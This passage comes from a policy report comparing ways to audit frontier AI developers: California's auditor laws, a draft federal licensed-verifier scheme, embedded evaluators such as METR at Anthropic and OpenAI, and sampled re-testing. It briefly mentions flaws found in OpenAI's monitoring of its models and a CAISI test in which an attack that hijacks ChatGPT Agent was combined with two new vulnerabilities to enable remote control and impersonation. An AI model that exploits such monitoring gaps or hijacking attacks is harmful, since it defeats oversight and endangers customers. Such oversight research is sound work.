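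California adopted part of the model on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets the criteria for an official IVO status, which auditors can seek voluntarily. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits in the state to register from 1 January 2029. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although CBS News titled its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers may still want an audit because it can reduce their legal liability.

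The independence rules are fairly strict. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. But the audits only assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's main frontier AI law requires certain developers to have a safety framework, and the frameworks differ, so an auditor could correctly pass both a developer that followed a demanding framework and one that followed a weak framework.

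The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared California's rules would conflict with national and international standards still in development. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. His order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies.

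The federal version would be compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explain how it would work:

1. CAISI licenses the verifiers and can revoke a licence if a verifier loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.
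2. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue hires a licensed verifier.
3. The verifier checks whether the developer has followed its framework, and also whether the framework is good enough.
4. The verifier reports to CAISI and can refer violations to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who have asked for referrals.

The third step goes further than California's laws because a developer could fail for having a weak framework. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the audits would happen every six months and that verifiers would have full access to records, staff and systems. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack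 or harmful action without meaningful human oversight. A developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. State laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, so fines for a single violation could exceed the highest state cap on the fourth day.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. They would also be more independent than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, because they wouldn't be employees of the company they checked. But the developer would still choose and hire them. Suppose three licensed verifiers miss a serious hazard 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. The average miss rate would be 30% if the government assigned them at random, but 50% if each developer picked the most lenient one.

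Revoking the worst verifier's licence would lower the second figure to 30%, but the government would first have to identify that verifier. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could have a clean record for years. CAISI would probably have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests. The draft would also protect verifiers from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. This might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

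None of this is law yet. The sponsors split up the draft, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Trahan's party will then control the House.

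The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while Trahan's new version would override only those less strict than the federal rules. Under that version, Illinois could lose its annual audits if Congress required one every six months, or keep them if its law were stricter in other ways.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, matching a promise Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made the same day.

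Anthropic has gone further towards keeping this promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

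Few evaluators will get these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. The third adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

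Anthropic also named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

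OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further negotiations. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's criticism.

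Outside reviewers' freedom to publish has nevertheless improved. In October 2025, METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of how the company had tested an open model for misuse, and OpenAI had limited which recommendations were in scope. By spring 2026, METR was openly disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

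METR has also shown that one team can examine several developers in the same way without a law or a central facility. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, so that METR could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the company. Such comparisons make it easier to notice when one company's safeguards are unusually weak. METR started on 16 February and published on 19 May, according to its *Featured Research*, and the report does not cover models developed after the middle of March.

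The main practical objection is that the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. A small team may find serious problems where it looks and still leave most of the company's work unexamined.

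Evaluators can use AI to read more, but their analysis is then somewhat less reliable. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than people, and one said the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

### Splitting the tests between government and developers

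With embedded evaluators, each developer still has its own tests. Under another arrangement, the government would run the tests that need classified knowledge, and developers would run the rest to a common standard. Outsiders would then repeat a sample of the developers' tests. Developers would pay for their own tests and the public for the classified ones. If a repeated test gave a clearly different result, the developer would have to explain the difference and perhaps rerun its other tests.

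Parts of such an arrangement already exist, including the NSA's classified hacking test and Scale AI's partnership with the US government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that the partnership saves governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. However, it proposed tests in mathematics, reasoning and coding, which don't require secret knowledge.

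Like UK AISI, CAISI has found flaws that a developer missed. In July 2025 it found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer for its customers. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. This is good evidence for using government specialists, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that they needed classified information.

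How much a sample can reveal depends on how common the faults are. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests and an outsider repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. If two of the 40 results are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%.

If eight results are wrong, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 92%. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a developer that is careless throughout, but not to catch a single false result on the most important test. Repeating 20 tests would raise the chance of catching at least one of two wrong results to 76%. Alternatively, the outsider could always repeat the tests with results closest to a threshold and choose the others at random.

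The developer must also submit its own results before it learns which tests the outsider will repeat, and both must test the same version of the model.

If all the tests cost the same, repeating a quarter of them adds about a quarter to the cost of running them. In the earlier example, where repeating every evaluation cost $24 million a year, repeating a quarter would cost about $6 million.

### How the designs compare

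The table rates each design on five criteria. "Record" means someone has done the work and published evidence about it. "Text" means the rating follows from a law, draft or agreement, which may work differently in practice. "Guess" means there is little direct evidence.

| Design | Consistency | Independence | Speed | Cost | Finding new dangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Low: no common method (text) | Low: companies choose their auditors (text) | High: no release has to wait (guess) | Low (guess) | Low (guess) |
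| Audits of the whole company | Medium, if one body oversees the auditors (guess) | Medium, if companies pay (guess) | Low: once a year in Illinois (text) | Medium (guess) | Medium (guess) |
| Licensed verifiers | Medium: one goal, several methods (text) | Medium: government licenses, developer hires (text) | Medium: every six months in the federal draft (text) | High (guess) | Medium (guess) |
| Embedded evaluators | Low: terms differ widely (text) | Medium: METR can publish, but with redactions (text) | Medium: METR covered four companies in three months (record) | Medium (guess) | High: METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring (record) |
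| Division of labour | High for the common tests (guess) | Medium: outsiders repeat only a sample (guess) | Medium (guess) | Medium (guess) | High for hacking: CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent (record) |

Some evidence supports the two "high" ratings for finding new dangers, but in both cases it comes from unusually skilled teams. A less experienced evaluator with the same access might find much less. METR and Redwood also did their work before OpenAI signed its agreements for embedded assessments.

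The cost ratings have the least support. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, but that money would also pay for research, standards and CAISI's own evaluations, and developers would pay the verifiers separately. Nobody knows what a verifier would charge for two audits a year. The rating for embedded evaluators is based on teams of about six. If Krell is right that each developer needs dozens of evaluators, embedding could cost more than licensing.

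The "medium" rating for licensed verifiers' ability to find new dangers could be too high or too low. Fathom expects competition to produce better tests, and it will if developers or insurers reward verifiers for finding problems. But if developers mainly want the cheapest certificate, verifiers will have little reason to look for a danger that CAISI hasn't told them to check for.
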